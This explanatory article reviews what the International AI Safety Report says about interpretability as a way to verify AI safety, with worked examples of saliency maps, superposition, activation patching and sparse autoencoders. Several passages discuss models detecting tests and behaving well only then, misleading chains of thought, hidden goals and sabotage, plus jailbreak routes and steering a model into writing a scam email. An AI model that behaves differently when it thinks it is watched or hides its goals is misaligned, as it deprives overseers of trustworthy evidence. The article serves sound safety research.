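# Whether interpretability can verify AI safety: the findings of the International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

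## What the International AI Safety Report is, and what verifying a model's safety would take

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Independent experts write it for governments, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The full editions cover what these systems can do, what risks they pose and what methods exist for reducing those risks. One family of methods is interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. If it worked well enough, a developer or a regulator could examine those workings before release to check that the model is safe, instead of waiting to see what it does. The report has repeatedly considered whether anyone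 can do this yet since 2024.

### A report for governments that recommends nothing

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from the most advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver the report, and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the first two editions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim report, came out on 17 May 2024 for the next summit, in Seoul. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first full report, followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris.

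Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report was too slow, so they issued a shorter Key Update in October 2025 on capabilities and their implications for risk. A second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November 2025, according to *Second key update* (2025), a page by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't include the research and model releases of 2026.

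A team of more than 30 people writes each edition, according to that second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one panel member, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States is not on the list of nominating countries. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with that feedback and with comments from industry. Their control over industry comments matters here because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, and the work it assesses includes Anthropic's inspection of its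 own models' internals.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not tell governments whether to accept evidence from interpretability. It can describe how well a method works and how much experts disagree about it. The closest thing to advice on this is in DSIT's summary of the interim report, which lists the limited understanding of models' inner workings among the main findings and adds that improving that understanding should be a priority.

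### Weights, activations and two ways of reading them

A general-purpose model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple processing units called neurons. The neurons are arranged in layers and pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called a weight. For example, a neuron might receive the numbers 0.5 and 2 over connections with weights 3 and −1. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, which gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. It then applies a fixed rule, such as "if the sum is negative, pass on zero; otherwise, pass on the sum", so here it passes on 0. If the first number were 1 instead of 0.5, the sum would be 1 and the neuron would pass on 1.

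The weights, 3 and −1, stay fixed after training. The numbers the neuron passes on, here 0 or 1, are called activations, and the network computes new ones for every input. Real models are more complicated (an "attention" mechanism, for example, determines which parts of the input matter most), but the same distinction between fixed weights and changing activations applies.

An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets a model's weights during training. The model makes a prediction, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this on billions or trillions of examples. This procedure scores only the model's output, so it does nothing to keep the model's internal workings orderly or to label them. The finished model is a file of billions or trillions of numbers. Bengio and colleagues add that networks spread information over many neurons, which makes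 it hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. These steps are output from the same weights as the answer, not a record of the computation that produced it. Bengio and colleagues write that reading them is an effective way to spot flaws in a model's reasoning, though it can be unreliable, and that a model trained to produce harmless-looking steps can learn to mislead.

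Researchers who want a better account have two broad options. One is mechanistic interpretability, in which they try to identify the parts of a network, and the steps between them, that produce a behaviour. Suppose a model completes the sentence "The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is the" with "euro". A mechanistic account might be that the early layers turn "Eiffel Tower" into a pattern of activations that stands for France (called a feature), and that later layers combine this pattern with the request for a currency to produce "euro". If this account is right, replacing the pattern for France with the one for Japan, and changing nothing else, should make the model answer "yen". If it still answers "euro", the account is at best incomplete, because the model has some other route to its answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which an explanation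 describes the computation that the model actually performs.

Representation-level interpretability is the less ambitious approach of reading or changing the patterns that stand for a concept, without explaining the full computation. A researcher could run several hundred true statements and several hundred false ones through a model, record the activations, and train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to tell the two sets apart. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations carry information about truth, or about something that happens to correlate with truth in those statements. The researcher still wouldn't know how the model computes that information or whether it uses it, though for some purposes this hardly matters.

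### Four claims of different strength

The claim that looking inside a model helped verify its safety could mean several things, and each would require very different evidence.

The most modest claim is that investigators can explain one output. If a model gave a patient dangerous advice, for example, they could learn why from a faithful account of the computation that produced it. They could not use that account to predict what the model will do with the next patient, because a different input produces different activations and may take a different route through the network.

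Detecting a known problem requires more evidence. Investigators know what they are looking for and have examples of it, as when they train a probe on lies. They need to show how many real cases the detector catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Both must be measured on cases that were not used to build it.

It is even harder to show that a class of problems is absent, for example that a model has no hidden harmful goals of any kind. Investigators then have to draw a conclusion from finding nothing, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find a problem if there was one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal, and uses a method that finds such goals 60% of the time when they exist and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.90), or about 4%. With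 a method that finds 95% of such goals, it would fall to about 0.6%. These figures are invented, and auditors can't look up the real ones. To measure how often a method finds hidden goals, they need models already confirmed to have them. Researchers can build such models on purpose, but a planted goal may not be as easy to find as one that arose by accident.

A guarantee, the strongest claim, covers every input within a stated range, including inputs nobody has thought of. The usual way to establish one is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions. In July 2026 Bengio, speaking as co-chair of a separate United Nations panel on AI, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

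Most engineering fields do not demand a guarantee of safety. Governments generally want safety assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system will avoid specified harms. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical risk thresholds. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. The same edition of the report rated methods that read model internals as neither common nor known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model.

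### What 3,000 clean tests are worth

Those other ways are mostly behavioural. Testers give the model many inputs and check its outputs. A perfect score on such a test would show less than most people expect.

Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of all inputs. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

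*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 3,000 this gives about 0.001, or 0.1%. In other words, if the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, a run of 3,000 passes would turn up less than 5% of the time, and this is what it means to bound the rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence. (A handy approximation is 3/*n*.)

One failure in a thousand would be fine for many products, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them made one request a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 700,000 failures a week. That might be tolerable if the failures were clumsy sentences, but not if they were working instructions for a weapon. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure, and for one in a billion they would need about three billion.

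The 0.1% bound is the favourable case, because the formula holds only under two conditions. The first is that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 inputs are 30 scenarios in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of a scenario always pass or fail together, the testers have effectively run 30 tests, and the bound rises to about 9.5%.

The other condition is that the tests resemble deployment, the real use of the model after release. Formally, the test inputs must be a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in deployment. They never quite are, and the evidence that Bengio and colleagues collect suggests that the difference can be large. Some researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense, and others by using a language that is rare in the training data. In one study, fine-tuning models to sound warm raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage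 points, while their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. The errors included endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice. Malicious users make the difference larger because they deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Testers can partly address this problem through red-teaming, in which people or automated systems play the attacker and search for inputs that bring out a model's worst behavior. Red-teaming finds many problems, but Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low. The result depends on who is on the red team, what instructions and access they have, and how many rounds of attack they run.

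More and better tests might shrink all of these gaps, but they might not help if a model can tell when it is being tested. By the 2026 edition, it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only 300 of the 3,000 tests then give evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the bound loosens to about 1%. The testers do not know which tests these are or how many there are. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results can put a bound on its behaviour in deployment.

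The main reason to examine a model's internals is that two models can give the same well-behaved answer for different reasons. One would give it whether or not it was being tested, while the other gives it because it has detected the test. Their activations should differ somewhere, and a good enough method could find the difference.

Examining a model's internals does not remove the sampling problem, though. Activations exist only while a network processes an input, so a researcher who studies them during tests sees only what the network computes on the test inputs. If a harmful computation starts only in a situation that no tester reproduced, the recorded activations will not show it. The weights determine what the model would compute on any input, but they are much harder to interpret on their own. Probes also depend on sampling, because a researcher fits a probe to one set of examples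 and it may not work on others.

### The safety case, and where internal evidence would fit

Evidence of this sort needs to be part of an argument, such as a safety case. Bengio and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe when people use it in a stated context. Some AI companies' frameworks for managing severe risks already refer to safety cases.

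A simple safety argument might conclude that a certain model, working as a programming assistant inside a company, will not sabotage the company's software. Several different premises could support this conclusion, and evidence from model internals would bear on each differently.

| Premise | Evidence from behaviour | What model internals could add |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not able to carry out serious sabotage | Tests of the relevant skills | Signs that the model is holding back during the tests |
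| The model has no tendency to attempt it | Ordinary tests and red-teaming | A search for hidden goals that comes up empty |
| If it did try, safeguards would stop it | Staged attempts to get past the safeguards | A monitor that reads activations while the model works |
| The test results carry over to deployment | A comparison of the tests with real use | Signs of whether the model recognised the tests, and whether this changed its behaviour |

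The premises differ in how much evidence they need. A monitor only needs to detect a known problem, and it can miss some attempts as long as the developer knows roughly how many and has other safeguards. The premise about tendencies needs evidence that a whole class of problems is absent, so the difficulty about hit rates also applies to it. Internals matter least for the first premise, at least while models are weak, because a model's motives don't matter if it cannot do something even when testers help it and train it for the task. As models become more capable, the first premise provides less assurance, so the argument has to rest more on the other three.

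A safety case needs some things that examining a model's internals cannot provide. Judging whether a model is "acceptably" safe requires a decision about how much risk to tolerate, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions about this before a release. Verification also depends on access, and outsiders can use many leading models only through an online interface, where they can send inputs and read outputs. They can therefore repeat a behavioural test but not an inspection of the activations. Unless the developer gives outsiders deeper access, a government has to take a safety case's claims about model internals on the developer's word.

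## The May 2024 interim report: early methods for explaining model outputs

DSIT's interim report, the first edition, came out when GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra were among the most capable models. The highlights of its executive summary give only one example of a technical safety method falling short, which is that researchers have only "severely limited" ways to explain how a model arrived at a particular answer. The report uses "explaining" and "understanding" interchangeably, for any account of how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs that people can follow.

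### How the wording varied, and the reasons behind it

The conclusion of DSIT's report states that researchers "currently cannot generate human-understandable accounts" of how models reach their outputs and decisions. The chapter on assessing models is milder, describing research on explaining model outputs as "nascent" but adding that it has sometimes improved practical diagnostics and helped researchers find vulnerabilities.

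The interim report comes closest to addressing verification in its chapter on technical mitigation. It concludes that mechanistic interpretability "has not yet been useful and competitive with other ways to analyse models" in practice. It adds that mechanistic interpretability cannot rule out harmful or unexpected actions, though it could offer "a useful lens into how models work". Methods that read a model's internal representations can help establish whether the model has a specific capability, but the report describes them as imprecise. It also warns against asking a model why it did something, because the answers tend to mislead. Training rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, whatever the reasons behind them.

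Several reasons for this verdict appear in DSIT's report. Nobody designs a model's internals, so there is no blueprint to compare them with. The writers liken scientists' understanding of these models to their understanding of brains or cells, rather than of aeroplanes or power plants. Scale makes this worse. Researchers had worked out thoroughly how some networks operate, but those were very small networks doing very simple tasks. Techniques that stretched to larger models were unreliable or needed major simplifying assumptions. (The writers put the first work on sparse autoencoders, a way of separating a model's features, in this group.)

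More computing power would not make interpretations easier to verify. If a researcher claims that a group of neurons detects sarcasm, there is usually no independent record of what those neurons do. The writers therefore want interpretations to be tested by whether they help with some other task, such as finding a bug. On many such tasks, interpretability tools did not consistently beat simpler techniques. Explanation methods also often disagreed with one another. Research was further limited because companies increasingly kept their best models private. The writers also cite a survey of dozens of corporate uses of explanation tools, which found that the tools helped people develop models but rarely gave end users the transparency that policymakers hoped for.

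DSIT's report records very little disagreement about these methods. The writers state once that the potential of current techniques to help with rigorous assessments "is debated", but they do not identify the sides. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel could have their differing views printed in an annex, and only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did. He found the tone too negative and asked for more on societal impacts and human rights assessments, but did not mention interpretability. Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the process for this edition to avoid conflicts of interest, so any objections from researchers at AI companies, who had produced some of the cited work, would not have been recorded.

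The report raises two open questions. The first is what should count as an explanation, including whether it has to be in plain language or can be complex mathematics, and whether it has to predict what the model would have done with a different input. The second is whether to interpret the internals at all. Some researchers proposed checking neural network outputs that people can read and verify, rather than interpreting the internal states. Bengio is an author of the paper cited for this idea, as are David Dalrymple and Stuart Russell, two of the report's senior advisers. According to the report, nobody had yet obtained quantitative guarantees this way for a state-of-the-art model.

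The interim report cites studies of older methods to support its warning that explanations can be wrong. Three matter most here, partly because the 2026 edition cites them again.

### Saliency maps and the random-weights test

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. For an image classifier, this gives one score per pixel, which researchers display as a heat map over the picture. For a language model, it gives one score per word or piece of a word.

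The simplest way to compute the scores is to ask how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. If *f* is the model's score for "bird" and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the saliency of that pixel is the size of the gradient:

*S*ᵢ = |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|

Suppose a small model has three inputs and computes *f* = 3*x*₁ − *x*₂, ignoring *x*₃. The saliency scores are then 3, 1 and 0, so the first input looks most important. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input itself. If the inputs are 0, 5 and 2, this variant gives 0, −5 and 0, so the second input looks most important. Both results are correct. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input, while the variant measures how much each input contributed to this output. But someone who sees only one of the maps, labelled "what the model looked at", would not know which of these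 it shows.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a way to test saliency maps without knowing the correct explanation in advance. They reasoned that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the last layer towards the input, and recomputed the map as they went. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so if the map still looks like the original, the original was not describing what the network had learned. In the second test, they trained networks on images with random labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn, and checked whether the maps still picked out the parts of the image that identify the real object.

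Adebayo and colleagues report that the outputs of certain saliency methods did not depend on the model or on the process that generated the data. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). The paper also describes networks trained on handwritten digits with random labels. These networks could do no better than guess, yet many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for a picture of a zero.

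*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how explanation maps for a picture of a bird changed as the model's weights became random. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, as it should. So did the map from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, although what remained looked like a noisy drawing of the bird's edges. In the map that multiplies gradient by input, the bird's outline stayed visible throughout. Black pixels have a value of 0, so their product is 0 whatever the gradient is, while bright pixels get scores of some size even when the gradients are noise. The picture therefore shows through, and viewers take it for a sign that the model was relying on the bird.

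Adebayo and colleagues compare this to edge detection, a standard image-processing technique that outlines the objects in a picture. An edge detector needs no model or training data, but its output would look like a good explanation because people expect a model to notice those objects. They warn against judging maps by eye alone and conclude that methods that fail the tests are unsuitable for debugging a model or explaining what it learned.

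The digit example is weaker evidence than the random-weights test. A white digit on a black background leaves a map little else to highlight, and a network that memorised random labels may really have used the digit's pixels to do so. The random-weights test does not have these problems. A sound method must pass it, but a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass too, since new weights would give new speckle.

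Researchers still use the test, and a method can be built to pass it. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, whose maps changed greatly when its weights were randomized. But there is still no known correct explanation to compare a passing map against. Saliency also has a narrower use than the word "explanation" suggests. If a model gives a patient dangerous advice, a perfect map might show that the name of a drug mattered most, but it would not show what the model did with that name.

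### Superposition, and a neuron that seemed to mean one thing

To find out what a model did with an input, researchers have to look at the activations between the input and the output. Single neurons are the obvious place to start, but a neuron often doesn't stand for just one concept. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

A layer with two neurons has two dimensions, so its activations are a point in a plane and a feature is a direction in that plane. Two features fit comfortably at right angles. To fit three, the network can space them 120 degrees apart, using directions of length 1:

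- **v**₁ = (1, 0)
- **v**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- **v**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot product of **v**₁ and **v**₂ is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs give the same value. If the three features are present with strengths *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, the reading for the first is therefore

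*a*₁ − 0.5*a*₂ − 0.5*a*₃

The last two terms are interference from the other features. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A neuron that outputs zero for any negative sum removes this interference, leaving 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, each reads as only 0.5. When all three are present at that strength, the directions cancel and every reading is 0, so the information is lost.

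Superposition thus helps a network only if few features are present at once. This condition plausibly holds for language, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. Superposition also works better in larger layers. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of only about 0.03 in magnitude, so a layer of that size can hold far more than 1,000 features with little interference between any two.

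This makes the model harder to interpret. In the plane above, the first neuron's activation is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three. It also makes the model harder to edit, because adding the first feature to the activations lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. DSIT's report notes that edits to a model's internals typically have unintended side effects, and this may be one reason why.

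Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how this kind of geometry can mislead a careful researcher. They ran a large dataset of sentences through BERT, a 2018 language model much smaller than today's, and looked at the sentences that most activated a chosen neuron in its final layer. This is a standard way to find out what a neuron does. The top sentences shared a pattern, which suggested that the neuron stood for one simple concept. When they used other datasets, the same neuron appeared to stand for something else.

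Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrow range of English sentences found in common text collections. The three-feature plane is far simpler than BERT, but it shows how these two causes could combine. A neuron in the next layer that reads the direction opposite to **v**₁ responds at −1 to the first feature and at 0.5 to each of the other two. Suppose the second feature is "mentions a date" and the third is "is a question". In a collection of encyclopedia articles with many dates and almost no questions, the neuron's top sentences would nearly all contain dates. In a collection of interview questions without dates, they would all be questions. A researcher using either collection would see a clear pattern but would find only one of the two features that activate the neuron.

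Their analysis also distinguishes directions that track a concept everywhere from those that track it only in one region of the activations or within one dataset. The practical advice is to use several datasets, which helps but doesn't remove the problem, because several datasets are still a sample. An auditor who tests a neuron only on ordinary medical text might label it "medical advice" and never learn that it also responds to requests for poisons. The same risk applies to any feature that people label by looking at the inputs that activate it most, including sparse autoencoder features.

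The problem extends beyond single neurons. Researchers sometimes study a simplified version of a network because it is easier to understand. The simplified version can match the original on familiar inputs but behave differently on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) presents this as another case where common approaches lead to misleading conclusions.

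### Activation patching and the dormant route

Activation patching tests for a cause, whereas looking at which inputs activate a neuron shows only a correlation. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies some activations from the first run into the second and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

Suppose a model correctly completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Paris". For each sentence, the researcher subtracts the model's score for "Paris" from its score for "Rome". Say the difference is +4 for the Colosseum sentence and −4 for the Louvre sentence (invented figures).

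1. Run the Colosseum sentence and save all the activations.
2. Run the Louvre sentence, but at layer 5, at the position of the word "Louvre", replace the activations with those saved for "Colosseum".
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and measure the difference again.

If the difference is now +3, the patch has moved it by 7 out of a possible 8, or about 88% of the way from "Paris" to "Rome". The researcher then repeats the patch at other layers and words. Patching layer 5 at the word "is" might do nothing, and patching layer 20 at the landmark's name might move the difference only to −3.5, or about 6% of the way. These results suggest that the model's answer depends on information that sits at the landmark's name in the early layers, and that by layer 20 the model has moved this information elsewhere, probably to the end of the sentence, where it produces the answer.

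This is much better evidence than a heat map because the researcher has intervened and seen the result. But it doesn't show what the copied activations represent, since they contain everything that distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre at that point, including age, country and purpose. To isolate the city, researchers patch only a subspace, meaning one or a few directions within the activations. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, uses an algorithm to search for a direction that produces the desired change in the output, so researchers don't have to guess it.

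Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a search can find a direction that the model does not actually use. A network with three neurons is enough to show how. It takes in a number *x*, and its neurons behave as follows:

| Neuron | Activation | Weight on the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | 0 | Carries the information, but nothing reads it |
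| 2 | always 0 | 2 | Could affect the output, but is dormant |
| 3 | *x* | 1 | Does the real work |

The output is 0 × *x* + 2 × 0 + 1 × *x*, which is *x*. An input of 5 gives activations (5, 0, 5) and output 5, and an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and output 1. Copying neuron 3 from the first run into the second gives (1, 0, 5) and output 5, so the patch correctly identifies the neuron that determines the output.

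We can instead patch the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2. The two runs differ by (2, 2, 0) along this direction, so the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This is a perfect result by the usual standard, but the network never uses that direction to compute its output. The patch used information from neuron 1, which has no effect on the output, to activate neuron 2, which is normally inactive.

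A researcher can catch this by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patching what is left. Here that leaves neuron 2, whose activation is 0 in both runs, so the patch does nothing and the apparent success disappears. Makelov and colleagues found the same kind of illusion in real language models, both on factual recall and on a task in which the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They also gave an example in which subspace patching worked as intended, where earlier manual analysis had already shown where to look.

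Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose method was under criticism, replied within months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They showed that the critics' definition of an illusion was broad enough to cover intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it could reject explanations that the critics themselves would accept. This might happen because a direction that a network really uses may also have a small component along neurons that later layers ignore. They also argued that the illusions seen in practice came from how the critics had trained and evaluated their patches, but they credited the critics' examples with moving the field forward.

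The two camps may have been closer than their papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger signed the reply, and DSIT's report lists an A. Geiger, presumably the same person, as a co-author of the 2024 conference version of the critics' paper. The camps mostly disagree about what to call an illusion and how often one occurs, and neither paper settles the second question. The three-neuron arithmetic holds whether or not the effect is called an illusion, so a patch that changes the output as predicted does not prove that the model normally produces the output that way.

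This fault persists because it does not depend on the model's age or size. It can affect any method that writes into activations, including steering. Suppose *x* in the three-neuron network measured an intention to sabotage something, and a developer tried to delete it by removing the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2. For an input of 5, the activations would change from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output would fall to 0, so the problem would appear to be gone. But neuron 3 would still hold the 5, and any other part of the model that read neuron 3 would still act on it.

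## The January 2025 report: sparse autoencoders and their limits

The first full edition, which DSIT published in January 2025, kept the interim report's verdict. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states in its key findings that techniques for explaining why a model produced a given output "remain severely limited", although researchers "are making some progress". Most of the work cited for this progress uses the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Between the two editions, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied them to GPT-4, while other researchers found faults that limit their use for verifying safety.

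### The report's conclusions

In its harshest passage, in the chapter on technical challenges, the report states that developers have only a "minimal ability" to explain why a model made one decision and not another. The developers of a web search engine, by contrast, can explain what each file of code does and find out why the engine returned a particular result. The report repeats the interim report's criticisms of interpretability techniques and cites the same studies of saliency maps, BERT neurons and subspace patching, along with two newer papers on sparse autoencoders and circuits. It adds that researchers who understood a model well enough could edit its weights to change a behaviour, but that the best tools had not yet proved useful and reliable for this.

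The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 calls it "unclear" whether interpreting a model's internals could offer "guaranteed safety assurances", because networks spread information over so many neurons. It also suggests that modern systems may be too complex for guarantees. Computer scientists cannot currently promise that "System X will not do Y". The report says little about claims weaker than a guarantee, such as a known detection rate for one particular problem, beyond remarking that a deeper understanding "could be useful in many ways".

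The chapter on assessing risk barely mentions interpretability. The *International AI Safety Report* describes four layers of assessment (tests of the model, red-teaming, field tests and studies of long-term impact), none of which requires looking inside the model. Model internals come up mainly in a passage on outside evaluators' limited access to models. In the chapter on monitoring, the report describes explanation methods as a useful part of the evaluation toolbox, but warns that they give only a partial understanding and that more research is needed to show how useful they are in practice.

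The International AI Safety Report credits interpretability research with several advances. Researchers could now automatically find features for people and places, and for errors in code or descriptions of how to make drugs. These features could help developers search training data and outputs for dangerous material on a scale that human reviewers can't match. In a preliminary study, researchers had even given part of this work to an AI agent with interpretability tools. The study was small, but according to the report, there was no clear barrier to scaling it up.

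Knowledge of models' internals had also improved both attacks and defences. Some researchers built defences that use the concepts a network represents. Others found that language models represent the refusal of a harmful request in a simple way, which attackers can exploit. According to the report, attackers still had the advantage, though its summary of the chapter describes no clear winner. It also suggests that further progress may favour defenders of closed models, because attackers can't see inside those models.

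It remained unclear whether interpretability would be useful enough to "substantially inform model training and testing", which the *International AI Safety Report* lists as an evidence gap. The report also describes another way to assure safety, in which developers would combine a specification of unwanted outcomes, a model of how the world responds to actions, and a verifier that checks each proposed action before the system takes it. Nobody had yet demonstrated a practically useful guarantee of this kind for general-purpose AI.

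Companies reviewed this edition but not the interim report. The reviewers included Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both develop sparse autoencoders, but not OpenAI. The January report cites the same Anthropic and OpenAI papers as evidence of progress and as examples of unreliable techniques. Both descriptions are fair, because a sparse autoencoder can find features that people recognise without accounting for much of what the model does.

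### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are designed to address superposition, which occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. If a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores 20,000 features, it has too few neurons to give each feature its own, so a sparse autoencoder is trained to find 20,000 directions that might separate them.

Researchers first run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Each recording is a vector **x**. The autoencoder then processes it as follows:

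1. The encoder multiplies **x** by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and sets any negative number to zero. This gives one value *f*ᵢ per feature, and training pushes most of these values to zero.
2. The decoder has a direction **d**ᵢ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds the results, plus a constant vector, to get the reconstruction **x̂**.
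3. The training algorithm computes a loss, which measures how badly the autoencoder did, and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce it.

In symbols, with ReLU standing for "set negative numbers to zero":

**f** = ReLU(*W***x** + **b**)

**x̂** = **c** + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ

Loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, weighted by a number *λ* that researchers choose. A higher *λ* gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions.

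Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the autoencoder has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The constants are all zero and *λ* is 0.1. For the activations (4, 3), the encoder computes −0.5, −1 and 5, and setting the negative numbers to zero leaves 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), a perfect reconstruction, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The first two directions could also reconstruct (4, 3), with values of 4 and 3, but the loss would be 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7. Training therefore favours the reconstruction that uses one feature.

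The penalty also causes an autoencoder that minimises this loss to understate the strength of its features. If the third value were 4.95 instead of 5, the squared error would be 0.0025, but the penalty would fall to 0.495. The total loss would therefore fall from 0.5 to 0.4975.

The autoencoder's training loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful. Researchers hope that sparse features will be meaningful because most concepts are absent from most sentences, but any other equally sparse code that reconstructs the activations equally well would achieve the same loss. After training, people or AI models label the features by reading the inputs that activate them most.

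### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* showed that the method could split the 512 neurons of a toy language model into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to interpret. Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* four days after the interim report came out. In it, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported that the method also worked on a commercial model, which had not been obvious beforehand.

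Anthropic researchers trained three autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, meaning that their squared error was at most 35% of the error from always guessing the average activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million live features.

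Some features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to flattery, deception, dangerous material or bugs in code.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether features affect behaviour by steering the model: they fixed one feature at a chosen value, decoded the result and let the rest of the model continue from there. They also added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen feature changed. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude claimed to be the bridge. When they turned up a feature for scam emails, it wrote a scam email, which it would normally have refused to do.

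These results show that the features can influence the output. But ten times the normal maximum is far outside anything the model would compute by itself, so the results, like those from activation patching, don't show how the model normally produces that output.

Anthropic's follow-up study, *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, 2024), tested how steering 29 features related to social bias changed the same model's answers. Within a moderate range, steering could shift the answers without much damage to the model's general abilities. However, steering a feature often affected kinds of bias that its label gave no reason to expect. The *International AI Safety Report* cites this study to support its judgement that editing tools were not yet useful and reliable.

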